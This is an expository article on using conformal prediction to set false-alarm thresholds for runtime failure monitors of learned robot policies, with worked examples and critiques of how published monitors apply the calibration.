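# Conformal calibration of false-alarm rates for runtime monitors of learned controllers

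## What a false-alarm rate is and how conformal prediction sets a threshold

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a controller while it runs and raises an alarm when a number it computes, the anomaly score, crosses a threshold. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for setting that threshold from a modest number of recorded normal runs. It keeps the false-alarm rate below a level the user has picked in advance, whatever the distribution of the scores. This guarantee depends on an assumption about how the recorded runs relate to the next one, and that assumption causes most of the difficulties for machines that act over time.

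A learned controller gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by an engineer. A typical example is a robot policy, a neural network trained on human demonstrations to produce the robot's next few movements from camera images and joint positions. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) worked with policies that sort blocks, stack them, fold a rope into a pretzel and push a chair under a table. Such policies can fail in more ways than anyone can list beforehand, and staging failures to collect examples may endanger the robot and anything nearby. Successful runs are easier to collect, so the usual monitor learns what success looks like and measures departures from it.

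That measurement is the anomaly score, a number for each time step that is higher when the situation or the action looks less like normal operation. Römer and colleagues compute two such scores. For the first, they train a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs. If the copy is poor on a new observation, that observation is probably unfamiliar. For the second, they draw many candidate movements from the policy at the same moment and measure how scattered they are. Their monitor sums each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both sums are too high. The response to an alarm depends on the installation. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes halting the policy so that a user can intervene, while Römer and colleagues also mention switching to a safe fallback or asking a human expert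 to demonstrate the task.

A rollout is one complete run of a controller on a task. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines the detection time $T_\delta$, when the alarm is raised, as the first time the score exceeds the threshold $\delta$, or infinity if it never does. A false alarm is an alarm during a normal or successful rollout. Each one interrupts a robot that was working properly, and people who get too many stop paying attention.

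### From hand-set thresholds to conformal anomaly detection

Many engineers set the threshold by eye, plotting some scores from good runs and drawing a line a little above them. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, point out that someone who works this way cannot say how often the threshold will flag normal observations by mistake. The scores have arbitrary units, so nobody can tell from a score of 3.7 how often a healthy robot produces one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, make the same complaint about machine-learning detectors in general, which supply neither the distribution of scores on normal data nor a threshold that limits false positives. An engineer could assume a bell curve and place the threshold some number of standard deviations above the mean, but the accuracy of the stated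 error rate would then depend on how well the bell curve fits the scores.

Conformal prediction avoids the distributional assumption. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it to put error margins around the outputs of any predictive model, and their 2005 book remains a standard reference. Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman used it to raise alarms in surveillance, where operators face large numbers of tracks from vessels, aircraft, vehicles and people, nearly all of them routine. Their 2011 paper, *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance*, presented a detector with what they called a "well-calibrated false alarm rate".

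Their follow-up paper, *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012), describes the procedure. The detector scores a new track against all earlier ones, computes the fraction of tracks that look at least as strange, and raises an alarm if that fraction falls below a level $\varepsilon$. If normal tracks are independent draws from one distribution, the frequency of false alarms settles near $\varepsilon$ over time. For robots, it matters that the detector compares whole tracks rather than single position reports. It also matters that the score cannot fall as a track grows longer, so checking an unfinished track repeatedly does not push the probability of a false alarm above $\varepsilon$. *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025) credits Cai and Koutsoukos with later applying the method to cyber-physical systems such as autonomous vehicles.

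### The split conformal threshold

The version in common use today is split conformal prediction, so named because it splits the normal data into a part for building the score and a part for setting the threshold. The second part is the calibration set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general algorithm for prediction sets. For an alarm it comes down to this, with $\alpha$ as the false-alarm rate that the user is willing to tolerate:

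1. Build the score function on one part of the normal data and then freeze it.
2. Compute the score of each of the $N$ normal examples in the calibration set.
3. Compute $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Sort the $N$ scores from low to high. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest.
5. Raise an alarm on a new example if its score is above the threshold.

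An example here is anything that yields one score. For now, each example is a whole rollout, and its score is the highest one reached during the rollout. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) scores rollouts this way, which is current practice in robotics.

The claim is that a new normal example sets off the alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. The proof is short. Call the calibration scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ and the new score $S_{N+1}$, and suppose first that no two are equal. Line up all $N+1$ of them in increasing order and ask where the new one stands; its place in the line is its rank. The monitor stays silent if $S_{N+1}$ does not exceed the $k$-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below $S_{N+1}$, which is to say when its rank is $k$ or lower. If every rank from 1 to $N+1$ is equally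 likely, then

$$P(\text{no alarm}) = \frac{k}{N+1} = \frac{\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil}{N+1} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. Because rounding up adds less than one to $k$, the rate also cannot fall below $\alpha$ by as much as $1/(N+1)$. The threshold is therefore not wastefully high.

The argument assumes that the new score is equally likely to take every rank; the rest holds for any sorted list of numbers. This assumption follows from exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable when reordering them does not change their joint distribution. If $N+1$ distinct scores are exchangeable, all $(N+1)!$ orderings are equally likely. The new score is in any given place in $N!$ of them, so each place has probability $N!/(N+1)! = 1/(N+1)$. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the proof does not require independence, as Angelopoulos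 and colleagues note. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because each card that comes up changes the odds for the rest.

When the monitor alarms only if a score is strictly above the threshold, tied scores can only make alarms rarer. Breaking ties at random restores the exact rate.

Step 1 matters because calibration examples that also helped to build the score function tend to score as more normal than fresh examples do. A new score is then not comparable with the calibration scores, and the threshold comes out too low. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate data for building the score function and setting the threshold. In their experiments they used one set of rollouts for both, to save on collection, and report that this worked well. Their theorem does not cover this reuse, so their evidence for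 it is limited to the tasks they tested.

The proof of the bound does not depend on the quality of the score. A monitor that used random numbers as scores would satisfy the bound, but it would raise alarms on failed rollouts at the same rate as on good ones. Calibration controls the false-alarm rate, while the monitor's ability to detect failures depends on the score.

### The conformal p-value

The same rule has a second form, which is handier when a monitor has to report how unusual something is as well as whether to sound the alarm. The conformal p-value of a new example is

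$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le N : S_i \ge S_{N+1}\}}{N+1},$$

the share of all $N+1$ scores, the new one included, that are at least as high as the new score. Small values mean unusual. For a normal example, exchangeability and the absence of ties make $p$ equally likely to take each of the values $1/(N+1), 2/(N+1), \dots, 1$, so the chance that $p \le \alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Raising an alarm when $p \le \alpha$ is the same decision as raising one when the score exceeds the $k$-th smallest calibration score; the two rules never disagree.

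The "1 +" in the numerator counts the new example itself. Without it, the p-value could be zero, which would imply a certainty that a finite sample can't justify.

### Fifty successful rollouts

Suppose an engineer has 50 successful rollouts, the number Römer and colleagues used for each simulated task, and will accept false alarms in 10 per cent of normal rollouts. Then $(1-\alpha)(N+1) = 0.9 \times 51 = 45.9$, which rounds up to $k = 46$. The threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 scores, which is the fifth largest. A new successful rollout exceeds it with probability $5/51$, about 9.8 per cent. In terms of p-values, the alarm sounds when at most four of the 50 calibration scores are as high as the new one.

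The $N+1$ is easy to leave out by accident. The plain 90 per cent quantile of 50 scores is the 45th smallest, and a new normal rollout exceeds it with probability $6/51$, or 11.8 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent target. With thousands of scores, the difference is negligible.

The 9.8 per cent is an average over everything that is random, including which 50 rollouts the engineer recorded. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. A different set of 50 rollouts would give a different threshold and a different true false-alarm rate, sometimes well above 10 per cent.

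There is also a floor on the size of the calibration set. The recipe asks for the $k$-th smallest of $N$ scores, so $k$ must not exceed $N$. That means $(1-\alpha)(N+1) \le N$, which rearranges to

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

The smallest usable calibration set has 9 examples for $\alpha = 0.1$, 19 for $\alpha = 0.05$, and 99 for $\alpha = 0.01$. With fewer examples, only an infinite threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, so the monitor never raises an alarm. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) uses this convention of setting the threshold to infinity. The p-value gives the same minimum sizes because it cannot go below $1/(N+1)$. With 50 calibration rollouts, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.02, so no rollout can have a p-value of 0.01 or less, however unusual it is.

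Experiments on physical robots quickly run into this limit. Römer and colleagues had only 10 successful rollouts for each of their two real-world tasks, and they averaged their results over ten target rates from 1 to 10 per cent. Ten rollouts are enough for the 10 per cent target, but at 9 per cent the threshold would have to be the 11th smallest of 10 scores. Their theorem for a constant threshold therefore gives a usable value at only one of the ten settings on the real robots. Even the 50 simulated rollouts are too few for the 1 per cent target.

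### Three rates under one name

So far, each example has been one rollout with one score. A monitor running on a robot computes a score at every time step and can sound the alarm at any of them, so "false-alarm rate" becomes ambiguous. Authors use the term for at least three quantities.

The per-step rate is the probability of an alarm at a given time step of normal operation. The per-rollout rate is the probability of at least one alarm in a normal rollout. *Progress Probes $P^2$* uses the per-rollout sense when it defines the false-positive rate as the probability that $T_\delta$ falls within the maximum length of the task, given success. For systems without natural episodes, such as a plant that runs for months, people use the time to the first false alarm instead. The expected value of this time when nothing has changed is called the average run length.

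The per-rollout false-alarm rate depends on how correlated the time steps are, as well as on the per-step rate. With 100 independent steps and a per-step rate of 5 per cent, a normal rollout raises no alarm with probability $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6 per cent, so about 99.4 per cent of normal rollouts contain a false alarm. If the steps are perfectly correlated, so that all of them cross the threshold or none does, the per-rollout rate is 5 per cent. Real scores lie somewhere between these extremes. The middle rows of the table come from a toy model in which the score stays constant for a while and then jumps to a new independent value.

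| How the 100 steps depend on each other | Normal rollouts with at least one false alarm | Alarmed steps in such a rollout, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly correlated | 5% | 100 |
| Constant for 20 steps at a time | 22.6% | 22 |
| Constant for 10 steps at a time | 40.1% | 12 |
| Independent | 99.4% | 5 |

In every row, the average number of alarmed steps per rollout is five, because averages add up whether or not the steps are independent. Correlation between steps changes only how the alarms cluster. The per-step rate doesn't measure this clustering, which matters a great deal to an operator who has to walk over to the robot each time it stops.

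Besides thresholds with a per-rollout guarantee, Römer and colleagues tested a simpler one that takes a quantile of the calibration scores separately at each time step. They state that their bound does not apply to it. Averaged over their tasks and over target rates of 1 to 10 per cent, the monitor with this step-by-step threshold flagged 35 per cent of successful rollouts. With one constant threshold, set from the highest score of each calibration rollout, it flagged 13 per cent. Neither number is a clean test of the theory, because most test rollouts took place under deliberately altered conditions, such as blocks of a new size. But the conditions were the same for both thresholds, so the difference between them must come from the calibration. The step-by-step threshold also caught far more of the failures, 91 per cent against 59. It scored higher on timestep-wise accuracy, the measure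 Römer and colleagues used to choose among the threshold types, which rewards predictions for being early as well as correct.

A per-step false-alarm rate determines the average time between false alarms, but not how they are spaced. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which describes a detector of attacks on a monitored system, sets $\alpha = 0.001$ on data that arrive every 10 seconds and translates this into one expected false alarm roughly every three hours. This is correct as a long-run average, since a thousand samples take 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours. But if the alarms come in bursts of ten, the same average means a burst about every 28 hours. In *Testing randomness* (2020), Vovk makes a related distinction between procedures that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm and procedures that limit only how often false alarms occur. For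 a system that runs indefinitely, a fixed per-step rate can limit only how often they occur, which is the weaker guarantee.

### Why time steps do not fit the proof

Applying the recipe to individual time steps can produce a false-alarm rate far above the target, even with thousands of steps. Suppose the target is one in a thousand and the calibration set contains 50 rollouts of 100 steps each, giving 5,000 scores. In the extreme case where the score stays constant throughout a rollout, these are 50 different numbers, each repeated 100 times, so the effective sample size is only 50. The recipe gives $k = \lceil 0.999 \times 5001 \rceil = 4996$, which picks out the largest of the 50 numbers. A step from a new normal rollout exceeds it with probability $1/51$, or about 2 per cent, which is roughly twenty times the target.

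The proof fails at the step that uses exchangeability. Each calibration score has 99 copies in the calibration set, while the new score has none. Swapping the new score with a calibration score changes this pattern, so the orderings are not equally likely and the ranks are not uniform. Dependence among real scores is less extreme, but Barber and Pananjady describe even short-range dependence in time as a strong violation of exchangeability.

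Besides being correlated, the scores drift. Römer and colleagues found that their scores vary considerably during a rollout and are often lowest at the very start, as expected, since reaching towards a block and letting go of it are different activities. A single threshold from pooled steps will be too lax in the easy phases and too strict in the hard ones. Comparing step 90 of the new rollout only with step 90 of the calibration rollouts removes the drift and restores exchangeability, because the 51 scores now come from 51 separate rollouts. However, this gives only a per-step rate, so the effects shown in the table above still apply. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead uses a functional band, a threshold that varies over time and is calibrated so that a whole normal score curve stays below it with a chosen probability.

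The monitor has to decide at each time step whether to raise an alarm, but the rank argument cannot be applied directly to the time steps of a rollout, because successive steps are correlated and their distribution changes as the task proceeds.

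## Calibrating on whole rollouts

Researchers in robot failure detection usually treat the whole rollout as one data point, so fifty rollouts of 100 steps count as 50 observations instead of 5,000. The rank argument compares rollouts only with one another, so the steps within a rollout may depend on each other in any way. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gives this reason for calibrating its monitor on complete trajectories, and *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) lists four more recent monitors that do the same.

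The approach rests on one fact about exchangeability. Let $g$ be any fixed rule that turns a complete rollout into a single number. If the rollouts $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_{N+1}$ are exchangeable, so are the numbers $g(\tau_1), \dots, g(\tau_{N+1})$, because reordering the rollouts reorders the numbers in the same way. The split conformal threshold $c$, computed from the $N$ calibration numbers, therefore satisfies

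$$P\big(g(\tau_{N+1}) > c\big) \le \alpha.$$

We still need a rule under which the monitor raises an alarm at some step exactly when $g$ exceeds $c$. With such a rule, the per-rollout false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$.

Calibrating on whole rollouts avoids having to assume that correlation fades within some number of steps, or model how the score changes between reaching and grasping. The score at step 80 may depend on everything before it. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the bound holds with nine calibration rollouts as well as with nine thousand, and it limits the share of good runs that the monitor interrupts, which is the rate an operator notices. An experimenter can also work towards exchangeability between rollouts by resetting the scene each time and drawing every starting position in the same way, but no such procedure makes consecutive steps within a rollout exchangeable.

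### The highest score of a rollout

The simplest rule summarizes each rollout by its highest anomaly score, $M = \max_t x_t$, where $x_t$ is the score at step $t$. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever $x_t$ exceeds a constant threshold $c$, then a rollout contains at least one alarm exactly when $M > c$. We can therefore calibrate the false-alarm rate per rollout by setting $c$ from the highest scores of the calibration rollouts.

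Römer and colleagues prove this for their monitor, FIPER, and call the method simple but conservative. Its false-alarm rate is as close to $\alpha$ as with any split conformal threshold, but it can miss failures. A constant threshold has to be high enough for the phase of a normal rollout with the highest scores, such as contact with an object. In a phase where scores are usually low, a failing robot can then score far above normal without setting off the alarm.

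### A running total

Agia and colleagues use a score that never decreases during a rollout. Their monitor, STAC, is for policies that propose the next $h$ actions, execute the first $k$, and then propose $h$ new ones. Successive plans therefore overlap in $h-k$ actions. The plans should roughly agree on those actions if the policy is working well, but a failing policy may plan to pass an obstacle on the left and, a moment later, on the right. Because such policies are random, comparing just two individual plans would be misleading. STAC instead samples a batch of plans each time and computes a statistical distance between successive batches over the overlapping actions. The anomaly score $\eta_t$ is the sum of these distances from the start of the rollout up to step $t$.

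A distance is never negative, so $\eta_t$ never decreases. A rollout therefore contains an alarm if and only if its final total is above the threshold, so Agia and colleagues take the conformal quantile of the final totals from successful calibration rollouts. Laxhammar and Falkman relied on the same property for their vessel tracks in 2012.

This is mathematically the same as the highest-score rule, because a sum that never falls is highest at its last step. A sum detects a rollout that is slightly worse than normal at every step, even when no single step would reveal the problem. But the threshold sits near the top of the totals that complete, successful rollouts reach, so the monitor can't flag a rollout that goes wrong early until its accumulated inconsistency passes that level. The total also grows with the rollout's length, and Römer and colleagues found that cumulative scores recognise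 failed rollouts mostly because they last longer. They instead use windowed sums, which can fall, so the threshold has to come from the highest value rather than the last.

### A band around the normal curve

Unlike the constant threshold, a functional band follows the phases of the task. Diquigiovanni and colleagues developed the construction for functional data, in which each observation is an entire curve. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, brought it into a robot monitor called FAIL-Detect. It goes as follows:

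1. Divide the calibration rollouts into a curve group and a width group.
2. From the curve group, compute the mean score $\mu_t$ at each step and a measure of spread $s_t > 0$.
3. For each rollout in the width group, compute its largest scaled deviation, $D = \max_t \,(x_t - \mu_t)/s_t$.
4. With $n$ rollouts in the width group, let $q$ be the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest of these deviations.
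5. Raise an alarm at step $t$ if $x_t > \mu_t + q\,s_t$.

For the proof, we first fix the curve group, so $\mu_t$ and $s_t$ are fixed curves and $D$ is a fixed rule that turns a rollout into a number. The width-group rollouts and the new one are still exchangeable, so $P(D > q) \le \alpha$. Rearranging the inequality in step 5 gives $(x_t - \mu_t)/s_t > q$, which holds at some time step exactly when $D > q$. So the probability of an alarm anywhere in a normal rollout is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds for every curve group, so it also holds on average over them.

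Xu and colleagues consider two choices for the spread $s_t$. A constant makes the band equally wide at every step. The other choice is the largest distance from the mean at step $t$ among the curve-group rollouts, after discarding the rollouts that stray furthest. This makes the band wider at steps where normal rollouts vary more. Like a poor anomaly score, a poor choice of $\mu_t$ or $s_t$ makes the monitor worse at detecting failures, but the false-alarm bound still holds.

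### Four steps, worked through

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a task has four steps, with a difficult grasp at the second, and the user accepts false alarms in 20 per cent of normal rollouts. Three successful rollouts form the curve group, with scores (1, 4, 3, 2), (2, 8, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 4, 1). Their mean curve is (2, 6, 3, 2), and the largest distances from it are (1, 2, 1, 1). Four more successful rollouts, P to S, set the thresholds. The last two rows are failures that occur after the thresholds are set.

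| Rollout | Scores at steps 1 to 4 | Highest | Total | Largest scaled deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, successful | 2, 7, 3, 2 | 7 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Q, successful | 1, 5, 3, 2 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R, successful | 2, 9, 4, 2 | 9 | 17 | 1.5 |
| S, successful | 1, 6, 2, 3 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Object dropped after the grasp | 2, 6, 7, 8 | 8 | 23 | 6 |
| Slightly clumsy throughout | 3, 8, 4, 3 | 8 | 18 | 1 |

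With four rollouts, $\lceil 0.8 \times 5 \rceil = 4$, so each threshold is the largest of the four values: 9 for the highest score, 17 for the total and 1.5 for the scaled deviation. The scaled-deviation threshold gives the band (3.5, 9, 4.5, 3.5). If there are no ties, each rule has a false-alarm probability of exactly one in five.

The scores in the dropped-object rollout never reach 9, so the constant threshold misses the failure. The running total goes 2, 8, 15, 23 and sets off the alarm at step 4, when it passes the limit of 17. The band catches the drop at step 3, where the score of 7 is well above the limit of 4.5. Only the running total catches the clumsy rollout, because the total of 18 exceeds 17 while the score at every step stays inside the band. All three rules have the same guarantee, and the choice among them depends on the failures one expects.

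Setting the threshold at each step to the largest of the four calibration scores for that step instead gives (2, 9, 4, 3), which is lower than the band at three of the four steps. Each step then has a one-in-five probability of a false alarm, and if the steps were independent, 59 per cent of normal rollouts would contain an alarm.

### Splitting the budget over the steps

Separate thresholds for each step keep the per-rollout false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ if each step of a $T$-step rollout has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha/T$. This follows from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities, and it holds whatever the dependence between the steps.

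Splitting the budget over steps requires many rollouts. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 steps, each step has a budget of 0.001. That rate requires at least $1/0.001 - 1 = 999$ calibration rollouts, and with that many, the threshold at each step is the largest of the 999 scores. The highest-score rule needs nine rollouts for the same bound, and the functional band needs nine plus a few for the mean curve. An engineer with 50 successful rollouts could split the budget over five steps at most.

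Even with the 999 rollouts, the real false-alarm rate per rollout may be far below the target, because the union bound guards against the least favourable dependence between steps. If the 100 steps are independent, the rate is 9.5 per cent, close to the target. If the score stays constant for 20 steps at a time, the rate is 0.5 per cent, because there are only five separate chances of an alarm. Correlation between steps does not make the whole-rollout rules conservative in this way, because they use the largest deviation of each calibration rollout, and the steps in those rollouts are correlated in the same way as the steps in the new one.

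### Combining two scores

FIPER raises an alarm only when its observation score and its action score both exceed their thresholds at the same step. If each threshold is calibrated on whole rollouts at level $\alpha$, the combined false-alarm rate is also at most $\alpha$, however the two scores depend on each other. This is because every normal rollout with a combined alarm is also one in which the observation score exceeded its threshold, and that happens in at most a share $\alpha$ of normal rollouts. The proof by Römer and colleagues instead compares the probabilities one time step at a time, which by itself would not bound the rate over a whole rollout.

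The real rate may be much lower. If each score crosses its threshold in 10 per cent of normal rollouts and the two do so independently, both cross in 1 per cent, and fewer still cross at the same step. If they always cross together, the rate stays at 10 per cent. When the real rate is below $\alpha$, the thresholds are higher than necessary and the monitor misses more failures. An engineer could avoid this by calibrating the combined monitor directly, dividing each score by a scale fixed beforehand, taking the smaller of the two at every step, and using the maximum of those values as the rollout's score. The combined monitor would then have a false-alarm rate just under $\alpha$.

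Raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold has the opposite problem, because the combined false-alarm rate can exceed $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues combine a detector that scores the current camera image with a predictor that scores where the proposed action would lead. They calibrate the two separately at the same $\alpha$ and point out that the union bound limits the combined rate only to $2\alpha$. In one of their runs at $\alpha = 0.15$, with 75 successful rollouts of the policy OpenVLA, the predictor raised false alarms in 13, the detector in 14, at least one of them in 21 and both in 6. The combined rate was therefore 28 per cent, nearly twice the nominal level and just under the union bound of 30 per cent. Calibrating each part at $\alpha/2$ would bring the bound back to $\alpha$, as would calibrating on the larger of the two scaled scores. Agia and colleagues also run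 STAC alongside a vision-language model that assesses progress from video, and stop the robot if either raises an alarm. They claim no bound for the pair, because the vision-language model has no calibrated threshold.

### Rollouts of unequal length

The proofs require applying the same fixed rule $g$ to the calibration rollouts and the new one. Several published monitors depart from this in small ways, not all of which matter.

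Successful rollouts vary in length. This is harmless when using the highest score or the running total, because length is just another property of a rollout and the same rule applies to every rollout, however many steps it lasted.

A band needs a mean at step 90 even if half of the curve group had finished by step 70. One option that Liu and colleagues tested extends every shorter curve by repeating its last score, and keeps the final threshold for any rollout that outlasts all the calibration curves. The proof still holds with this padding because every rollout in the width group gets the same treatment, and the new rollout gets a slightly more lenient one, since the monitor stops checking once the robot has finished. However, the band is less informative late in the task, where the mean mixes the scores of robots still at work with the repeated last scores of robots that had finished.

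Liu and colleagues got their best results when they measured time as progress through the rollout. They rescale each calibration curve to run from 0 to 100 per cent of its own duration. A new rollout's final duration is unknown while it is running, so the monitor divides the elapsed time by the average length of the successful calibration rollouts. Because time is rescaled differently for the calibration rollouts and the new one, their deviations are no longer exchangeable, even if the rollouts are.

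A mismatch between the calibration and run-time clocks can make every normal rollout set off the alarm. Suppose half of all successful rollouts last 80 steps and half last 120, and each has a brief peak in its score at the midpoint. On the calibration clock, every peak falls at 50 per cent, so the band has a narrow bump there and is low elsewhere. The run-time clock assumes 100 steps, so the peaks arrive at 40 or 60 per cent, where the band is low, and every rollout triggers the alarm. Real durations and peaks are more spread out, which weakens the effect. The mismatch is easy to avoid by taking the average length from the curve group and running the width group on the same clock that will be used at run time.

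### One group of rollouts for both jobs

If the mean curve and the width are computed from all the calibration rollouts, each calibration curve pulls the mean towards itself and looks more typical than a new curve does. Dividing the calibration set avoids this but leaves fewer rollouts for the quantile. For a single step with $n$ independent scores of variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between a calibration score and the mean has variance $\sigma^2(1 - 1/n)$, while the difference for a new score has variance $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$. The calibration distances are therefore typically 2 per cent too small with 50 rollouts and nearly 10 per cent too small with 10.

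Reusing the rollouts for the spread does more harm. If $s_t$ is the largest distance from the mean at each step, and the same rollouts then set the width, none of them can have a scaled deviation above 1, so the band cannot rise further above the mean than the most distant calibration score at each step. Over 100 loosely correlated steps, a new normal rollout has many chances to exceed the band, and false alarms accumulate much as they do with a step-by-step threshold. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using about 30 per cent of the rollouts for the curve and 70 per cent for the width. Xu and colleagues split theirs similarly, with 7 and 23 successful rollouts in one of their towel-folding settings.

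The direction of the deviation also matters. Römer and colleagues measure deviations from the mean curve in both directions, although only a high score can cause an alarm. Their bound still holds, but rollouts that dip far below the mean widen the band for no benefit. The formula in Xu and colleagues' paper subtracts the score from the mean, which would rank rollouts only by how far they dip below the mean and would not limit upward crossings. This is presumably a misprint, since their text describes an upper threshold and Liu and colleagues subtract the mean from the score.

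### Quantiles without the correction

The split conformal threshold is a corrected quantile that uses $N+1$ where the ordinary quantile uses $N$. Agia and colleagues give the ordinary quantile in their main text and the corrected one in their proof. Römer and colleagues use the corrected quantile for the constant threshold but not in their theorem on the band. Xu and colleagues use the ordinary quantile throughout.

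The size of the error is easy to work out. Taking the $\lceil (1-\alpha)N \rceil$-th smallest of $N$ values as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of at most

$$\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{N+1}.$$

In the simulated nut-placing task of Xu and colleagues, 629 rollouts set the width of the band for one of the policies, and the false-alarm rate is 5.1 per cent against a target of 5. For towel folding on the real robot, with 23 rollouts, the threshold is the 22nd smallest deviation and the rate is $2/24$, or 8.3 per cent. With the correction, the threshold would be the 23rd smallest deviation and the rate would be 4.2 per cent. In five of their eight real-robot settings, fewer than 19 rollouts set the width. With so few, the corrected rule has no finite threshold at 5 per cent, but the ordinary quantile still gives a number, which hides the problem.

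Two groups that published monitors in October 2026 state that their calibration is approximate. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, track the objects in a scene, score departures from their normal relative motion, and set a functional band. They write that the corrected construction would control the error rate per trajectory, but they use the uncorrected quantile and so treat their level as approximate. Liu and colleagues state that their band aims at a coverage of $1-\alpha$ without a finite-sample guarantee, and they check the false alarms on separate test rollouts.

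The disclaimer may be stronger than necessary for Robot-WATCHDOG. If its episodes are exchangeable and different episodes set the curve and the width, the formula above still gives an exact, though slightly looser, bound. Correcting the quantile is not enough for REAP when it uses the progress clock, because the mismatch between calibration and run time would remain. Testing on held-out rollouts, as Liu and colleagues do, is a sensible substitute in that case. Rolland and colleagues report their accuracy per time step, which does not test a bound on whole rollouts.

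### Which rollouts belong in the set

Exchangeability also depends on where the calibration rollouts come from. To save effort, Agia and colleagues calibrated STAC on the human demonstrations used to train the policy, and false alarms rose significantly. They attribute this to the policy's small errors, which lead it into situations the demonstrators never visited, so its successful rollouts score worse than the demonstrations. Treating whole rollouts as data points could not help, because the two kinds of rollout come from different distributions. Robot-WATCHDOG calibrates on held-out expert demonstrations, so its threshold carries over to a learned policy only if the policy's good rollouts score like the experts'.

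Agia and colleagues also removed successful rollouts by hand when the robot had succeeded in an unacceptable manner, for instance with jitter. In their example of a robot closing a box, a success that damages the lids should not count as normal, because the monitor would then learn to tolerate the damage. The filter is reasonable, but it means the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$ only among rollouts that would have passed the same inspection. Jittery successes may set off the alarm far more often, and whether those alarms are false depends on how a false alarm is defined.

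### What the method costs

Rollouts are slow to collect because each new data point for the threshold requires another complete, successful run and a reset of the scene. A camera can record thousands of time steps in a few minutes, but they don't count as separate data points, so doubling the frame rate doesn't increase the sample size. A band needs extra rollouts for its mean curve, and a policy that succeeds half the time needs about two attempts for each usable rollout.

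The horizon must also stay fixed. A longer rollout gives the score more opportunities to reach a high value, so the false-alarm guarantee for a threshold calibrated on rollouts of at most 100 steps does not hold if the task is extended to 300. The problem is worst for the running total, because it grows even when every step is normal.

The bound applies once per rollout. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a robot that completes 200 normal rollouts a day may cause about 20 false alarms a day. The bound does not limit further alarms in the same rollout, so there may be several more if the operator dismisses the first and lets the robot continue.

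A pump, power plant or delivery vehicle that runs for months has no separate rollouts. Its whole history is one data point, which is not enough to compute a rank. Cutting the record into blocks of 100 steps and treating each block as a rollout does not solve the problem, because the blocks are not exchangeable either. The machine is not reset between them, so neighbouring blocks share the same weather, load and wear. The violation is less severe when the blocks are long or far apart.

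## Calibrating on one correlated stream when dependence fades

A machine that runs for months gives an engineer very few rollouts but many time steps. The engineer can apply ordinary split conformal prediction to those steps as if they were exchangeable and accept some error. The error is small when the dependence between steps fades quickly compared with the length of the recording. Barber and Pananjady wanted to explain why the unmodified method so often works on time series. *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Matni, 2024) is motivated by a robot that must act safely based on a single recorded trajectory.

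Most of this work concerns forecasting, where the goal is an interval that contains the next observation. If the anomaly score is the size of the forecast error, the monitor raises an alarm exactly when the observation falls outside the interval, so lower coverage means a higher per-step false-alarm rate.

### Why the last score is special

Correlation can break the rank argument with only three scores. Let $W_0, \dots, W_3$ be independent draws from one continuous distribution, and let each score be the sum of two neighbouring draws: $S_1 = W_0 + W_1$, $S_2 = W_1 + W_2$ and $S_3 = W_2 + W_3$. The middle score is the highest only if $W_2 > W_0$ and $W_1 > W_3$. These events are independent and each has probability $1/2$, so $S_2$ is the highest with probability $1/4$. Reversing the order of the draws swaps $S_1$ and $S_3$ without changing the joint distribution of the draws, so each of these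 two scores is the highest with probability $3/8$.

A monitor that calibrates on $S_1$ and $S_2$, and raises an alarm if $S_3$ is higher than both, has a false-alarm rate of 37.5 per cent on this correlated stream. If the scores were exchangeable, each would have probability $1/3$ of being the highest, and the rate would be 33.3 per cent. The rate is higher here because the monitor always tests the last score, which has only one neighbour. The neighbours of a high score tend to be high too and may exceed it, so the middle score, which has two, is less likely to be the highest.

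Barber and Pananjady simulated a longer version, in which each error is the sum of the current random draw and the $t$ draws before it, so errors more than $t$ steps apart are independent. They calibrated on $n$ steps with a target of 10 per cent and ran a million trials for each setting. The excess over the target grew roughly in proportion to $t/n$.

### Mixing and the switch coefficient

To turn this pattern into a theorem, we need a measure of how fast dependence fades. The usual one is the mixing coefficient $\beta(\tau)$. Cut a gap of $\tau$ steps out of the stream, then replace everything after the gap with scores from a second, independent run of the same process. If the gap is long enough, nobody could tell the difference. The coefficient measures how far this is from being true:

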